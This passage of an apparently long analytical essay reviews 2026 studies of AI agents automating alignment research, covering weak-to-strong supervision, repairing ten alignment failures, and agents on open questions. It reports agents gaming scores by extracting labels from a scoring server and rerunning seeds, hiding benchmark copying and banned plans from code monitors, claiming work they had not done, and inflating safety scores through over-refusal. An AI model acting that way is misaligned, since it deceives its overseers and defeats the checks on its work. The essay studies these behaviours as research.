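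Soares's estimates also come from the history of human science, where part of the delay is that educating new people takes time. A project can start new AI agents at once, with no attachment to the last framework, and could have a thousand of them each pursue a different framing. This would turn some serial work into parallel work. It would help most if the framings really differed, but copies of one model trained on the same literature might share the same blind spots.

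If AI researchers proposed a thousand framings of a problem, someone would still have to recognise the right one. In capability research, researchers can often test an idea by training a model and seeing whether it improves. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by a member of the AI Security Institute's alignment team, suggests that alignment may lack tasks on which an AI system can safely try something and learn from the outcome. Many conceptual mistakes would show up only when a dangerous system misbehaved.

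Even work that doesn't need deep thought can have slow steps. By Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, if a share s of the time can't be shortened and everything else becomes n times as fast, the whole process becomes 1/(s + (1 − s)/n) times as fast. If s is a tenth, infinitely fast agents would make a project only ten times as fast. Pistillo and colleagues quote a report from Anthropic that about 80 percent of the time in Claude's working sessions is spent waiting for human input. Faster agents could shorten such a session by at most a fifth. If the person always answered at once, the session would take a fifth as long.

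A waiting session uses almost no compute, and one person can keep many sessions open and return to each when convenient, so the 80 percent figure doesn't show that people are slowing Anthropic's research by a factor of five. But as agents get faster, the human steps take up a larger share of the total time. Pistillo and colleagues argue that companies therefore gain more from each further human step they hand to AI agents, and expect competition to push companies to hand over the rest.

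### Human review as a third input

Human review can enter the production formula in the same way as labour and compute. Call it H, meaning the amount of work that people can check properly, and give the three inputs equal weight:

Y = [(L^r + K^r + H^r)/3]^(1/r)

If H stays at today's level while labour and compute grow without limit, progress never exceeds 3 times today's pace at r = −1, or 243 times at r = −0.2. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody has measured the weights or r, and using one value of r for all three inputs is a simplification.

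The formula gives a rough estimate of how much the pause at Anthropic would speed up safety research. If safety research had 17 times the agents and experiment compute, but the same people reviewed its results, it would go about 5.5 times as fast at r = −0.2 and about 2.7 times as fast at r = −1. If review also grew 17-fold, because the project hired more reviewers or trusted AI systems to do the checking, research would go 17 times as fast.

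The project would have trouble hiring enough human reviewers, for the same reasons that alignment researchers are scarce. The value of the extra chips therefore depends heavily on how far AI systems can replace human reviewers. OpenAI and Anthropic already rely on AI systems to watch agents for dangerous behaviour. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from OpenAI's reports that only between 0.001 and 0.01 percent of its internal coding sessions reached a further review. Checking whether alignment research is correct is a different and harder job than this monitoring.

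The wider field of machine learning has a similar problem. In an abstract among ICML's *2026 position papers* (2026), Belinda Mo points to the rising number of conference submissions and argues that science already produces more than it can check. She expects autonomous agents to make the gap much wider. Chen, Wen and Kirchner's remark about researcher time concerns tasks with an automatic score. These need the least human judgement, so the shortage could be worse on other tasks.

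Carlsmith takes some comfort that poor evaluation also slows capability research and much other valuable automation, so companies have good reason to improve evaluation. But he thinks mistakes in other fields may matter less, so evaluation methods good enough for them may not be good enough for alignment. He also thinks the automation of science in general might come too late, after capability research has used up most of the time available.

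### The case that institutions are the bottleneck

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper from the machine learning conference ICML 2026, argues that useful automated alignment research depends on building institutional capacity, and that structural barriers are the main bottleneck. It challenges the plan of leaving alignment to future AI systems and disputes what it calls the "big" version of the case for automation, in which alignment research is short of intelligence and so will become more productive as the capabilities that make AI dangerous grow. Some researchers and forecasters conclude from this that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months.

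Events at the AI companies give the argument some support. A more intelligent AI researcher on OpenAI's Superalignment team would have needed the same chips and met the same refusals that Kahn's sources describe. Anthropic's managers decided to give safety a small share of research compute, and a limit on what the company's models can do did not force that choice. Sessions that wait for people and findings that nobody has time to check are also, at least in part, organisational problems.

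Other evidence suggests that the limit is intelligence. The share of research and development that Claude leads at Anthropic rose too fast in 2026 for institutional change at the company to be the likely cause. Better models probably explain much of the rise, though the index measures who does the work, not how much progress results. Leike's account of 2025 also fits poorly with the paper, because his company was not short of chips or staff when its work on hard tasks stalled. The cause looks more like a missing idea than a structural barrier, and a more capable AI researcher might supply that idea.

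The two explanations are compatible. When r is negative in the production formula, every input limits progress, and the slowest-growing one limits it more and more. Intelligence could limit alignment research more than institutions do now, and institutions could become the tighter limit once capable agents are plentiful. If so, the paper is wrong to treat intelligence as a minor constraint today but right about the 6 to 12 months, when agents would be abundant and review would have had little time to grow.

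Its argument therefore matters most for what a project does before that period. A company that believes the big claim can reasonably wait, since it expects better models to do the research later. But if reviewers, agreed standards of evidence and guaranteed access to compute take years to put in place, a company that waits will lack them at the end, when it can't buy them quickly. Members of a joint project would also have to agree on who may stop a training run and whose safety assessment counts, and extra agents would not settle that for them.

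## What automated researchers have done on alignment problems that have a score

In 2026, Anthropic published three studies of AI agents working on scored alignment tasks, all involving members of its Fellows programme. These studies are the most direct evidence so far on whether compute can produce progress in alignment, and their headline results are very good.

### Training a strong model under a weak supervisor

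Weak-to-strong supervision is a small-scale version of the problem behind Superalignment, which is that people can't reliably supervise systems much smarter than they are. A small language model, the teacher, labels training examples and gets some wrong. A larger model, the student, learns from those labels. A student that imitates its teacher exactly will repeat the teacher's mistakes, so researchers look for training methods that bring out what the student can already do.

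The usual measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the student's score when it is trained on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60 percent of the time and the ceiling is 80 percent. A method that gets the student to 64.6 percent has a PGR of 0.23, and one that gets it to 79.4 percent has a PGR of 0.97.

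The April study's main result comes from a task of predicting which of two chat replies is better. Two of the study's authors spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and the best reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days. Wen and colleagues gave each copy its own isolated workspace and a forum for sharing findings and code. The copies never had the correct labels, but they could send their predictions to a server, which returned a score.

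Some of the agents' methods were inventive. One, with a PGR of 0.93, searches the student for an internal pattern that gives consistent verdicts when the two replies swap places. It then gives more weight to the training examples where this pattern's verdict matches the teacher's. Another, with a PGR of 0.75, keeps the half of the examples whose labels best fit how the student groups similar texts. Wen and colleagues called that one "alien", though they found most of the methods simple and intuitive.

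The gap between 0.23 and 0.97 exaggerates the agents' advantage over people. The two researchers tuned methods that other people had published, while the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents also worked for 800 hours, compared with about 112 for two people working eight hours a day for a week. And they could get scores from the server as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues accept that this in effect made the test data a validation set, meaning data used to choose between methods. Part of any high score on such data comes from selecting the methods that did best on it.

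Results on other tasks are therefore more informative. The researchers applied two of the methods to judging whether maths solutions and code are correct, allowing changes to the methods' settings but not to the methods themselves. According to Anthropic's summary, the best method had a PGR of 0.94 in maths and 0.47 in code, and the code result was still twice the best human-tuned result. The runner-up reached 0.75 in maths but made the student worse at code. This method depends on the student's own guesses before training, which are much weaker for code than for maths.

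One of the agents' methods failed to transfer to a production model. When Wen and colleagues tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the gain was half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls it the agents' most effective method, but in the full account it scored 0.78 on the chat task, which was not the best score, so nobody has reported trying the best method at that scale. The researchers blame the way they asked Sonnet 4 for its own preferences, which gave too weak a signal for the method to correct the labels. They had tried only the simplest way of asking. They also observe that the agents' methods tend to exploit features of the particular models and data at hand.

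The setup made a large difference to the agents' results. In the main run, the researchers gave each agent a different and deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. Without these starting points, the agents soon settled on a few similar ideas and ended with almost three times the human score, instead of more than four times. A fixed workflow also hurt performance, because agents that had to propose, plan and code in a set order rushed into full experiments instead of running small tests first, as the other agents did.

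### How the agents gamed the score

The agents found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem, which none of the authors had predicted. In maths, one agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually right, so it told the student to pick that answer and ignored the teacher. In code, the agents worked out which solutions came from the same AI model and which models made more mistakes. They also ran the code against their own tests, which gave them the answers without the teacher or the student.

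Two other tricks exploited the scoring server. Some agents trained a model many times with different random seeds (numbers that determine the random parts of training), kept the one that happened to score best, and used it to train the next generation. Others extracted the correct labels for the five test examples they were least sure of. They changed their prediction on one example at a time and checked whether the score went up or down, which revealed the right answer.

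Wen and colleagues added patches, but the agents found new tricks. Limiting submissions worked only when agents got about ten over hundreds of hours of research. Under any looser limit, they budgeted their submissions more carefully. The team had also included test data from different sources to catch shortcuts, but in maths and code the shortcuts worked on that data too. The researchers therefore used the chat task, which was harder to game, for the main competition. Anthropic reports that the researchers detected and disqualified the entries that relied on cheating.

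To address this, they recommend testing methods on entirely new datasets. They did so for two methods, and those transfer tests are better evidence that the agents' best method generalises than the 0.97 score is, at least between tasks of this size.

### Repairing a model from one bad answer

Weak-to-strong supervision concerns future systems, but agents can also work on misbehaviour that models show now. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that starts from one example of a bad answer from a model. The agent guesses what kinds of request provoke the behaviour, generates harmful requests and harmless lookalikes, and retrains the model on a mixture of these and ordinary training data. It then adjusts the mixture and the training settings over 30 rounds. The goal was to bring the failure rate below 5 percent while losing no more than one point on tests of general ability.

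The team tried it on three failures in a model with 7 billion parameters: political bias, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to answer harmful requests) and sycophancy (giving way to a user who is wrong). On sycophancy tests that the agent had written but not used in training, the failure rate was 5.3 percent. On a benchmark from outside the project, the failure rate fell from 68 to 42 percent, which is a real improvement but still far above the rate on the agent's own tests.

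The agent did much worse on a second model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which easily lost its general abilities during retraining. To prevent this, the agent devoted 85 percent of the training data to ordinary examples, and the failure rate fell by just over 2 points. Zhang and colleagues suggest mixing safety data into a model's general training instead of adding it afterwards.

### Ten failures at once

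The August study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, is much larger and covers ten alignment failures. For each one, the team chose a small open model (roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters) that still had plenty of room to improve. The agents developed their methods on one set of benchmarks, and the team held out another benchmark for testing.

| Failure | What the model does | Held-out test |
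|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives way to a user's mistaken belief | Repeated pushback, new dataset |
| Jailbreaks | Answers a harmful request wrapped in a trick | A new family of tricks |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes | An agent using tools |
| Power seeking | Acts covertly or harmfully for needless advantage | Text-adventure games kept back |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false under pressure | A different incentive to deceive |
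| Hallucination | Makes claims its source does not support | Checking summaries |
| Social bias | Lets a person's group shape what it writes | Scenes with new occupations |
| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information where it should not | Cases under European privacy law |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the real goal | Games that reward unethical choices |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently without knowing | Science questions |

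Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, after four other agents had surveyed the literature for them. Each copy repeated a cycle. It chose a training method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results, so that it could not invent a justification afterwards. A monitor, which was another copy of Claude, then read the code. If the monitor approved, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one H200 chip and sent the model to a separate evaluator. It then shared the score and code with the other four copies so they could build on them.

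The monitor rejected any method that used benchmark data. It also rejected training answers written by the agent or by any larger model. Without this second rule, an agent could have taught the small model to imitate Claude, which would be weak evidence that the agent had found a good method. The rule matters because nobody will have a better-aligned model to copy when the model in training is the most advanced one.

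For each benchmark, the evaluator calculated how much of the distance to a perfect score the training had closed:

share closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (1 − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five benchmarks. The geometric mean of n shares is the nth root of their product. If a method closes 80 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and 10 percent on a third, the ordinary average is 57 percent but the geometric mean is 40 percent. A method that leaves any benchmark at or below its original level scores zero, so an agent can't do well by improving one benchmark and ignoring the rest.

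A model can also look safer because it has become less capable. The evaluator therefore tested general knowledge, school mathematics and instruction-following, and disqualified any method that caused a statistically clear drop in any of them.

The agents made progress on all ten failures, closing between 26 and 96 percent of the gap according to Anthropic's summary. Sycophancy was the hardest. The top method for each failure also beat the original model on the held-out benchmarks. For the remaining tests, the team chose the leading method with the best held-out score and applied it to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, where it still worked.

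The last test was Petri, an open-source tool for automated audits like those Anthropic runs on its own models. After each conversation, an AI judge rates the worst behaviour from 1 (safe) to 10. The team didn't use Petri to choose between methods, which makes it the cleanest test in the study. The agents' methods improved on the original models for almost every failure and conversation length, but by varying amounts. On prompt injection, the judge's rating fell from 8.7 to 2.1. On deception, the best method had closed 82 percent of the gap on the benchmarks, but its audit rating fell only from 7.5 to about 5.7, a little over a quarter of the way to 1.

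### The comparison with people

The team hired 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, each of whom had written a paper on at least one of the failures. The researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The team implemented each idea faithfully and scored it the same way as the agents' methods. On all seven failures, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average.

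The team does not call this a direct comparison, because the human researchers never saw a score and could not revise their proposals, while the agents learned from every method they tried. The scoring rule also makes it hard to score well on a first attempt, since the total is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the ability check and scored above zero. This doesn't show that the ideas were bad, because first drafts of training methods often need adjustment. The team adds that researchers at leading companies, with more time and stronger incentives, might have done better.

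Anthropic's summary makes the difference look larger than it was. It compares the agents' 85 percent on deception with 20 percent for people, but the 20 percent is the average of six researchers' proposals. The same summary reports that Claude's best method did 20 percent better than the best human proposal. Both methods had the same core idea, training the model to give the same answer with or without pressure. Claude's version added pairs of examples that differed only in whether a planted statement was true, so the model learned to respond to the statement's truth instead of contradicting everything.

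The experiment therefore shows that agents with feedback beat people without it. It doesn't show how the agents would compare with a researcher who had the same chips, the same evaluator and 48 hours. The team describes a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search through methods, and people refine what the agents find.

### Noise, lost abilities and repeated ideas

Choosing the best of about 150 noisy scores exaggerates the result. If all 150 methods were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best would still score about 13 points above average. The methods differ in quality, so the exaggeration is probably smaller, but it affects every benchmark figure above. The audit results don't have this problem, which is another reason to give them more weight.

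The ability check was also weaker than it sounds. Instruction-following got worse on all ten failures, and on five of them it fell by 9.5 to 12 points. The methods still passed because the check used only 200 test prompts, so a drop had to exceed about 11 to 13 points to count as clear. Any one drop could be chance, but all ten are less likely to be, although the ten runs used only five different models and so are not independent. The other abilities held up better, with general knowledge flat or higher on eight of the ten and mathematics on seven, though the method for reward hacking lowered the mathematics score by 10 points.

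Chen and colleagues seem to have become more cautious about claiming that the agents' methods preserve general capability. In the first version of the results, they wrote that the methods preserve it. In the later version, they wrote "largely preserves" and removed the word "reliably" from the title.

The agents' search was also narrow. On sycophancy, 98 percent of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a variation on a published technique. On power seeking, 95 percent trained the model to prefer one answer over another, mostly by the same standard method. The human researchers tried to widen the search on jailbreaks by giving a team of five agents five different human ideas, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods and the final scores were no better.

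This seems to conflict with the April study, in which different starting points helped a great deal. A likely explanation is that the large literature on sycophancy and jailbreaks already describes methods that work, so agents lose little by converging on them. Weak-to-strong supervision had no such method, so trying several approaches helped. If so, variety among agents matters most on less-explored problems, where copies of one model may be least able to produce it.

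The team also tried to force originality by having an AI judge reject any proposal that was not surprising enough. The new methods matched or beat the old ones on the benchmarks. In the audits, the more original method was much safer on power seeking but hardly better than no training on sycophancy.

### Cheating in the August study

After each run, AI monitors read the full records of the agents' work, including their written reasoning. They flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4 percent, as attempts to cheat. Some of these attempts fell into more than one category:

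- 26 resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score. One agent reasoned that "it's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model".
- 10 built training data that copied a benchmark's format and tried to hide this from the monitor.
- 8 disguised a banned plan in the description that the monitor would read.

Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked. None became a method that the team reported, so the precautions seem to have worked better than April's. The agents submitted a trained model instead of predictions, so they couldn't extract labels one at a time, and the operating system blocked their access to the held-out data.

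The 2.4 percent is still a minimum, because it counts only the cheating that the monitors recognised. Both monitors were Claude models, and they relied on agents writing down what they intended. The team acknowledges that its agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent that pursued a high score harder might tamper with the evaluation itself. An agent under pressure to pass a check will tend to make the mistakes the check misses, and Bowkis and colleagues worry that the same will happen when people review the work.

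### A weaker model aligns a stronger one

The bootstrapping plan depends on agents that can improve models more capable than themselves. In an early attempt at this, the August team asked Claude Sonnet 5 to repair a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. The agent worked on all ten failures together, and a Petri audit determined its score. It could create training data but could not change the training method.

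In about 60 hours, the agent tried more than 50 datasets. The best one closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect audit score, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8. That dataset contained only about 2,400 examples, which the agent built from simple templates and public datasets. Two published training recipes for open models used roughly 300,000 and 1.4 million comparisons.

This is the most striking result in the three studies and one of the hardest to interpret. Sonnet 5 was only slightly less capable than its student, scoring 156 against 158 on Epoch AI's index of general capability. The student had already received some training on alignment-related data before the agent started. The 65 percent was the agent's best result from more than 50 attempts, measured on the same audit whose score it was trying to improve.

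The audit also covered only ten failures, while a company's full training has to deal with many others, so the paper warns that the result doesn't apply to alignment overall. Anthropic's summary describes the winning data as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure, but that figure compares data for ten measured behaviours with a procedure meant to make a model safe to release. A fairer test would audit both models for failures the agent had never worked on.

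### Where extra compute stopped helping

The August runs give some idea of how results grow with compute. On average, the best score reached about 80 percent of its final value in the first quarter of a run. The audits suggest that some of the later gain may be worth little. On deception, a method from the middle of the leaderboard got an audit rating of 5.4, about the same as the winner's 5.7. On prompt injection, the middle method got 2.5 and the winner got 2.1. The team checked only four methods on each of two failures, so it treats this flattening as a question to investigate.

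Two larger runs, on models with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters, show the same slowdown. In each run, 12 agents worked for a week with eight H100s (an earlier Nvidia chip) apiece, and all ten safety measures counted towards one score. The average audit rating fell from 6.2 to 4.9 on the 32-billion-parameter model and from 6.5 to 4.3 on the 72-billion-parameter model. On the larger model, the agents found their best method 80 hours before the end, then submitted 112 more that were no better. The 96 chips could supply 7,680 chip-hours in that time, about a hundred times the training time of an entire run on one of the small models.

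The agents could have scored higher by making the models less helpful. On the 32-billion-parameter model, one attempt scored 48, while the best method that passed every check scored 22. The evaluator rejected the higher-scoring attempt because the model had begun to refuse harmless requests. Of the 73 rejected attempts on that model, 63 failed for this reason alone. The team doesn't claim that 22 is a limit, and a cleverer method might beat it. But in a week, the agents mostly found that they could raise the score by making the model refuse more, and more agents with the same ideas would probably find the same thing.

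A wider set of benchmarks seems to help more than a longer search. When the team had agents work on prompt injection with a single benchmark, their best method closed 71 percent of the gap on that benchmark but made the model worse on one of two others. The team repeated the test on jailbreaks, where 24 agents proposed 1,188 methods. The agents improved whichever benchmark they could see, but almost none of the gain carried over to benchmarks they couldn't see. So a project that spent its money only on more agents, with too few benchmarks, could get many methods that worked on only one benchmark.

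No outside group appears to have published a replication of any of the three studies by early October 2026, although the code for all three is public. The studies are also not fully independent of one another, because several people worked on more than one of them and Claude models served as researchers, monitors and judges. An outside team could learn a good deal by rerunning the audits with another company's model as judge.

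The studies support the claim that compute can already produce progress in one kind of alignment research, the search for a training method that reduces a failure people know how to measure. The search needs little human labour once it is running, but setting it up takes a fixed amount of work for each failure. Before accepting a benchmark, the August team read about 25 of its questions and 25 of the model's answers to check that it measured the right thing. At four to six benchmarks for each of ten failures, that means reading 2,000 to 3,000 items by hand, and some of the work will need repeating as models outgrow the tests. New or very rare failures have no benchmark, so the agents have nothing to optimise, however much compute they have.

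## Alignment questions that have no agreed score

In Anthropic's scored experiments, people chose how to score the work before the agents began to raise the score. How much alignment research compute can produce therefore depends on how many alignment questions have a score or could be given one.

### Three kinds of alignment work

In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) argues that people who talk about automating alignment mix up three activities that have different requirements.

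One category is empirical research, such as finding out which training method raises a benchmark score. It takes much the same skills as capability research, so Cotton-Barratt expects agents to learn it anyway and sees little reason to speed that up. He excludes benchmark design from this category. Researchers today do both together, and designing the benchmark is often the hardest part, but he can easily imagine agents taking over only the experiments.

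He groups benchmark design with conceptual research, which is harder to automate because there is no verifiable signal of progress. He suggests collecting training data from existing conceptual work, building better tools around current models, and writing benchmarks for conceptual skill. He thinks this would probably do good, although the same skill could also speed up dangerous technologies.

Direct work makes one particular system more aligned. An AI system might audit the training data, check the practice tasks, or supervise the model while it trains. Cotton-Barratt classes this work as engineering and empirical research as science. In the most ambitious version, a system that already cares about being aligned would review and steer its own learning. People would first have to be confident that the system cared enough, and it isn't clear how they could be.

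If an AI system did conceptual research well, it could choose the measures for the experiments, plan the direct work, and judge how far to trust both. Cotton-Barratt therefore thinks that automating conceptual research well would approximately solve the alignment problem. Direct work might also produce safe systems, but developers would struggle to be sure the systems were safe, and methods that worked on one generation of models could fail on the next. In his view, empirical and direct work mainly give researchers more time by keeping systems safe enough to avoid a catastrophe.

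An automated system would have to do conceptual research well, because convincing but mistaken work would introduce errors into everything that depends on it. Because this research has no agreed score, it is hard to automate, and it would also be hard to know whether someone had succeeded in automating it.

### A question with a score and a question without one

Researchers can score sycophancy by asking a model questions with known answers, having a simulated user insist on a wrong answer, and counting how often the model gives in. The agents that Chen and colleagues ran tried 221 methods for reducing it, and the best closed only 26 percent of the gap. But researchers can settle whether the next method is better by running the tests, including the held-out one.

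Suppose a laboratory tests a model's honesty by asking it questions in a neutral setting, asking them again when the model has a reason to lie, and counting how often the answers change. This works reasonably well on a small model, because its neutral answers are fair evidence of what it believes. The laboratory wants to know whether a good result would still be evidence of honesty in a model far more capable than the people testing it.

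A model that passes a consistency test for honesty might still be dishonest. A capable model could give the same false answer both times it is asked and still pass. It could also recognise the test and tell the truth only there. Testers also could not tell a true reply from a false one on questions they can't answer themselves.

One way to investigate is to train a capable model to deceive and check whether the test catches it. The result would be useful, but a model trained to deceive may do it more clumsily than one that came to deceive on its own. Whether the two are similar enough is another conceptual question. Agents could narrow the disagreement by training a hundred different deceivers and recording which tests catch which models. They could not settle it by improving a score, because any score would come from another test whose meaning was in doubt.

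Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, gives nearly the same example. David Africa, a researcher at the AI Security Institute, wants a definition of deceptive alignment (behaving well to hide other aims) that is precise enough for people to write a test and be confident it tests the right thing. He calls this work formalisation and considers it the main bottleneck. Three of the five research agendas he discusses still lack the right precise questions.

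Capability research has conceptual problems too, but it has outside checks. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay points out that developers can eventually judge capabilities by results such as revenue, while assessing alignment relies on human judgement that may be faulty. Developers can also recover from a failed capability project and try again, which may not be possible after a serious alignment failure.

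### Turning questions into numbers

Optimists answer that researchers give up on scores too early. Agents already do well on long tasks when they can see whether they are making progress, so optimists think an alignment project should start by looking for a version of its question that can be scored. The score can measure alignment directly, or something that leads to better alignment when it improves, such as how easily people can monitor a model.

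One of the optimists' examples is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave more widely. A researcher who wants to know whether certain training tasks cause this might spend a few hours building some. They estimate that for about the same cost, an agent could use a billion tokens to build and test many more, and the evidence would be much stronger whether or not the tasks turned out to cause it.

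The optimists accept that agents will cheat if the set-up lets them. They would keep the validation data out of the agents' reach and plant honeypots, which are tempting opportunities to cheat that expose any agent that takes one. Other safeguards rely on a monitor that reads the agents' records, but HackBench, a benchmark for such monitors, shows that they still need a lot of improvement.

Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, collected 169 records of AI agents doing machine learning research, all of which contained cheating. In 41 of them the agents cheated on their own initiative, and the team used a model to insert cheating into the other 128. The typical record had 264 commands and more than a million characters, with only one dishonest command. Monitors had to identify the exact dishonest commands. They were scored by F1, which combines the share of flagged commands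 that were dishonest with the share of dishonest commands that were flagged. If a record has one dishonest command, a monitor that flags it along with one honest command scores about 67 out of 100. The best monitor, Claude Opus 5, averaged 65.

This test is harsh because a monitor that noticed something wrong but named the wrong command got no credit. It also doesn't measure how often monitors accuse honest agents, because every record contained cheating. The agents rarely cheated when their instructions explicitly prohibited it, which is partly why the team had to insert so many cases. Better monitors and clearer instructions may well solve much of this problem, but they would not help if the measure itself is wrong.

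### Who chooses the measure

Another of the optimists' suggestions is to have agents search for the best way to filter harmful examples out of training data, scoring each method by the reduction in misalignment divided by the number of examples removed. This score can favor a filter that does almost nothing. A method that removes one example and reduces misalignment by 0.1 points scores 0.1, while a method that removes 1,000 examples and reduces misalignment by 30 points scores only 0.03. A person can fix this by setting in advance how many examples to remove, but has to notice the problem first. The person also has to decide how to measure misalignment, which is harder.

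Li and colleagues, who work mostly at Meta, tested whether an agent could take over this kind of choice. They asked an agent running on Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model to write a benchmark for research agents and improve it over ten rounds. After each round, other AI models attempted the benchmark's ten tasks, and AI judges checked whether the tasks were valid, correct, feasible and useful.

Without human direction, the agent's best benchmark was too easy to be informative, with Claude Opus 5 scoring 98 out of 100. The team then proposed testing whether a model can judge if an author's reply to a peer reviewer deals with the criticism. Opus 5 scored 83 on the benchmark the agent built from a person's one-sentence description, and 66 when a person wrote a detailed specification and chose the source material. In another run, on repairing training code that fails without an error message, the agent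 stopped making progress after five rounds. After a person gave it three instructions about how to build the tasks, Muse Spark's score fell to 64, compared with 88 in a copy of the run that continued without help.

The evidence is thin, because the comparison rests on one unaided run and each benchmark had only ten tasks. The AI judges ran on the same model as the agent, though they caught real defects, including a file that gave away the answers. It is also easier to make a benchmark difficult than to make it measure the right thing. If solvers score 98, the benchmark is clearly too easy, but you could not tell from any score that a very hard test of honesty was measuring the wrong thing. Li and colleagues expect agents to improve, but say that nobody yet knows how to delegate the decision about which problems are worth turning into benchmarks.

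### When better scores stop meaning better alignment

Cotton-Barratt describes a situation in which developers are better at building aligned systems than at measuring alignment. They could then get a worse result by optimising the best available measure than by following their best guess about how to train the system.

Choosing the method with the best test score can work worse than choosing one by reasoning if the test's errors are large enough. Suppose a method's score is its real effect on alignment plus an error that the test repeats every time it scores that method. Suppose also that real effects vary between methods with a standard deviation of 1 point, and errors vary independently with a standard deviation of 3. If agents try 150 methods, the best score will be about 8 points above average, but on average only 0.8 points of that will be real. A researcher who ignored the test and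 reasoned their way to a method one standard deviation better than average would gain 1 point. If errors varied only as much as real effects, the agents would gain 1.8 points. The two approaches gain the same amount when errors vary about 2.4 times as much as real effects.

More compute helps a little. Trying 15,000 methods instead of 150 would raise the agents' real gain from 0.8 to about 1.2 points, at a hundred times the cost. Repeating the test doesn't help, because it makes the same error each time. Adding a second test with independent errors of the same size would raise the real gain to about 1.1 points, nearly as much as trying 15,000 methods, at far lower cost.

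The calculation favours the agents because it assumes that errors are unrelated to real effects. Training a model against an honesty test might teach it to recognise the test, which would raise its score and make the model harder to trust. A longer search is more likely to find such a trick if one exists.

### Agents on open research questions

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on questions that had no score. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for tokens and extra money for chips. The papers' authors then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

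One question, which is close to alignment, was about the personas that language models adopt and how developers can control them. The other was about how to detect when a model that works with tables of data is given unfamiliar data. On a scale from 1 to 6, the authors gave the first paper a 2 and the second a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired broken chip set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own. But they abandoned their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after testing them on small datasets they had picked by hand or generated. The personas agent had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods. It got some positive results from the first, ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. The other agent tried a few signals, which failed, and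 concluded that no such signal could work. Its reviewer called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

Feedback made little difference. The agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft in up to fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the objections that the authors raised later. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of changing the experiments.

A shortage of compute doesn't explain the failures. The personas agent used just over a third of its token budget and the other used about 40 percent, although both had instructions to use the rest. A larger budget would not have helped, because the agents failed to find useful ways to use the one they had. This resembles Leike's account of Anthropic's stalled work on hard tasks, and it counts against the hope that many attempts can make up for poor judgement when there is no score to rank them.

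Two papers are a small sample, however, and the graders knew that an AI system had written them. One grader, Africa, had argued in March that AI systems lacked this kind of judgement. Nobody gave a human researcher the same question and six days to work on it, so the experiment doesn't show that a person would have done better. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on only one of the two questions, and saw nearly all the same failures. Stronger models have come out since.

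*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested some of these newer models on more questions. Ten scientists, mostly from American national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to published or forthcoming papers in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. About half, such as finding out where a theory breaks down, had no single quantity to improve. For each follow-up, the scientist specified the conditions a good paper had to meet, and an AI judge checked the agents' papers against them.

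Nine agents wrote 135 papers, and none met all the conditions. The judge failed 114 of them on honesty, most often because the agents claimed work they hadn't done or reported numbers that contradicted their own records. Kirgis and colleagues had found no significant cheating, but they looked for deliberate misrepresentation, while Lee and colleagues also counted mismatches between a paper and its code. The newest models did better. GPT-6 Astra, which was also the judge, passed 11 of its own 15 papers on honesty.

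The method supports part of the optimists' case. An expert can make an open question gradable without knowing the answer by writing down conditions that a good answer must meet. An AI system drafted the checklists, and the scientists made 112 edits. But each checklist covers only one question, and the expert has to know what a good answer would look like. Physicists often know this, but nobody has shown that experts do for the honesty test or the far more capable model.

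### Tests of research judgement

Researchers call the ability to choose good problems and good experiments "research taste". Several groups tried to measure it in late 2026, and their results varied with how much of the choice they left to the model.

The best model beat human experts when the problem was fixed and the score came quickly. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models and human experts eight machine learning problems and 40 hours on one H100 chip. The model or expert designed each experiment and interpreted the result, while a separate agent wrote the code. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best expert's results with less than half the chip time, a ratio of 2.3 (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Since December 2025 this ratio has doubled about every three months for the leading models. Their final scores, regardless of chip time, improved much more slowly, doubling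 every 14.6 months. A ratio of 2 on problems like these helps a project as much as chips that run experiments twice as fast.

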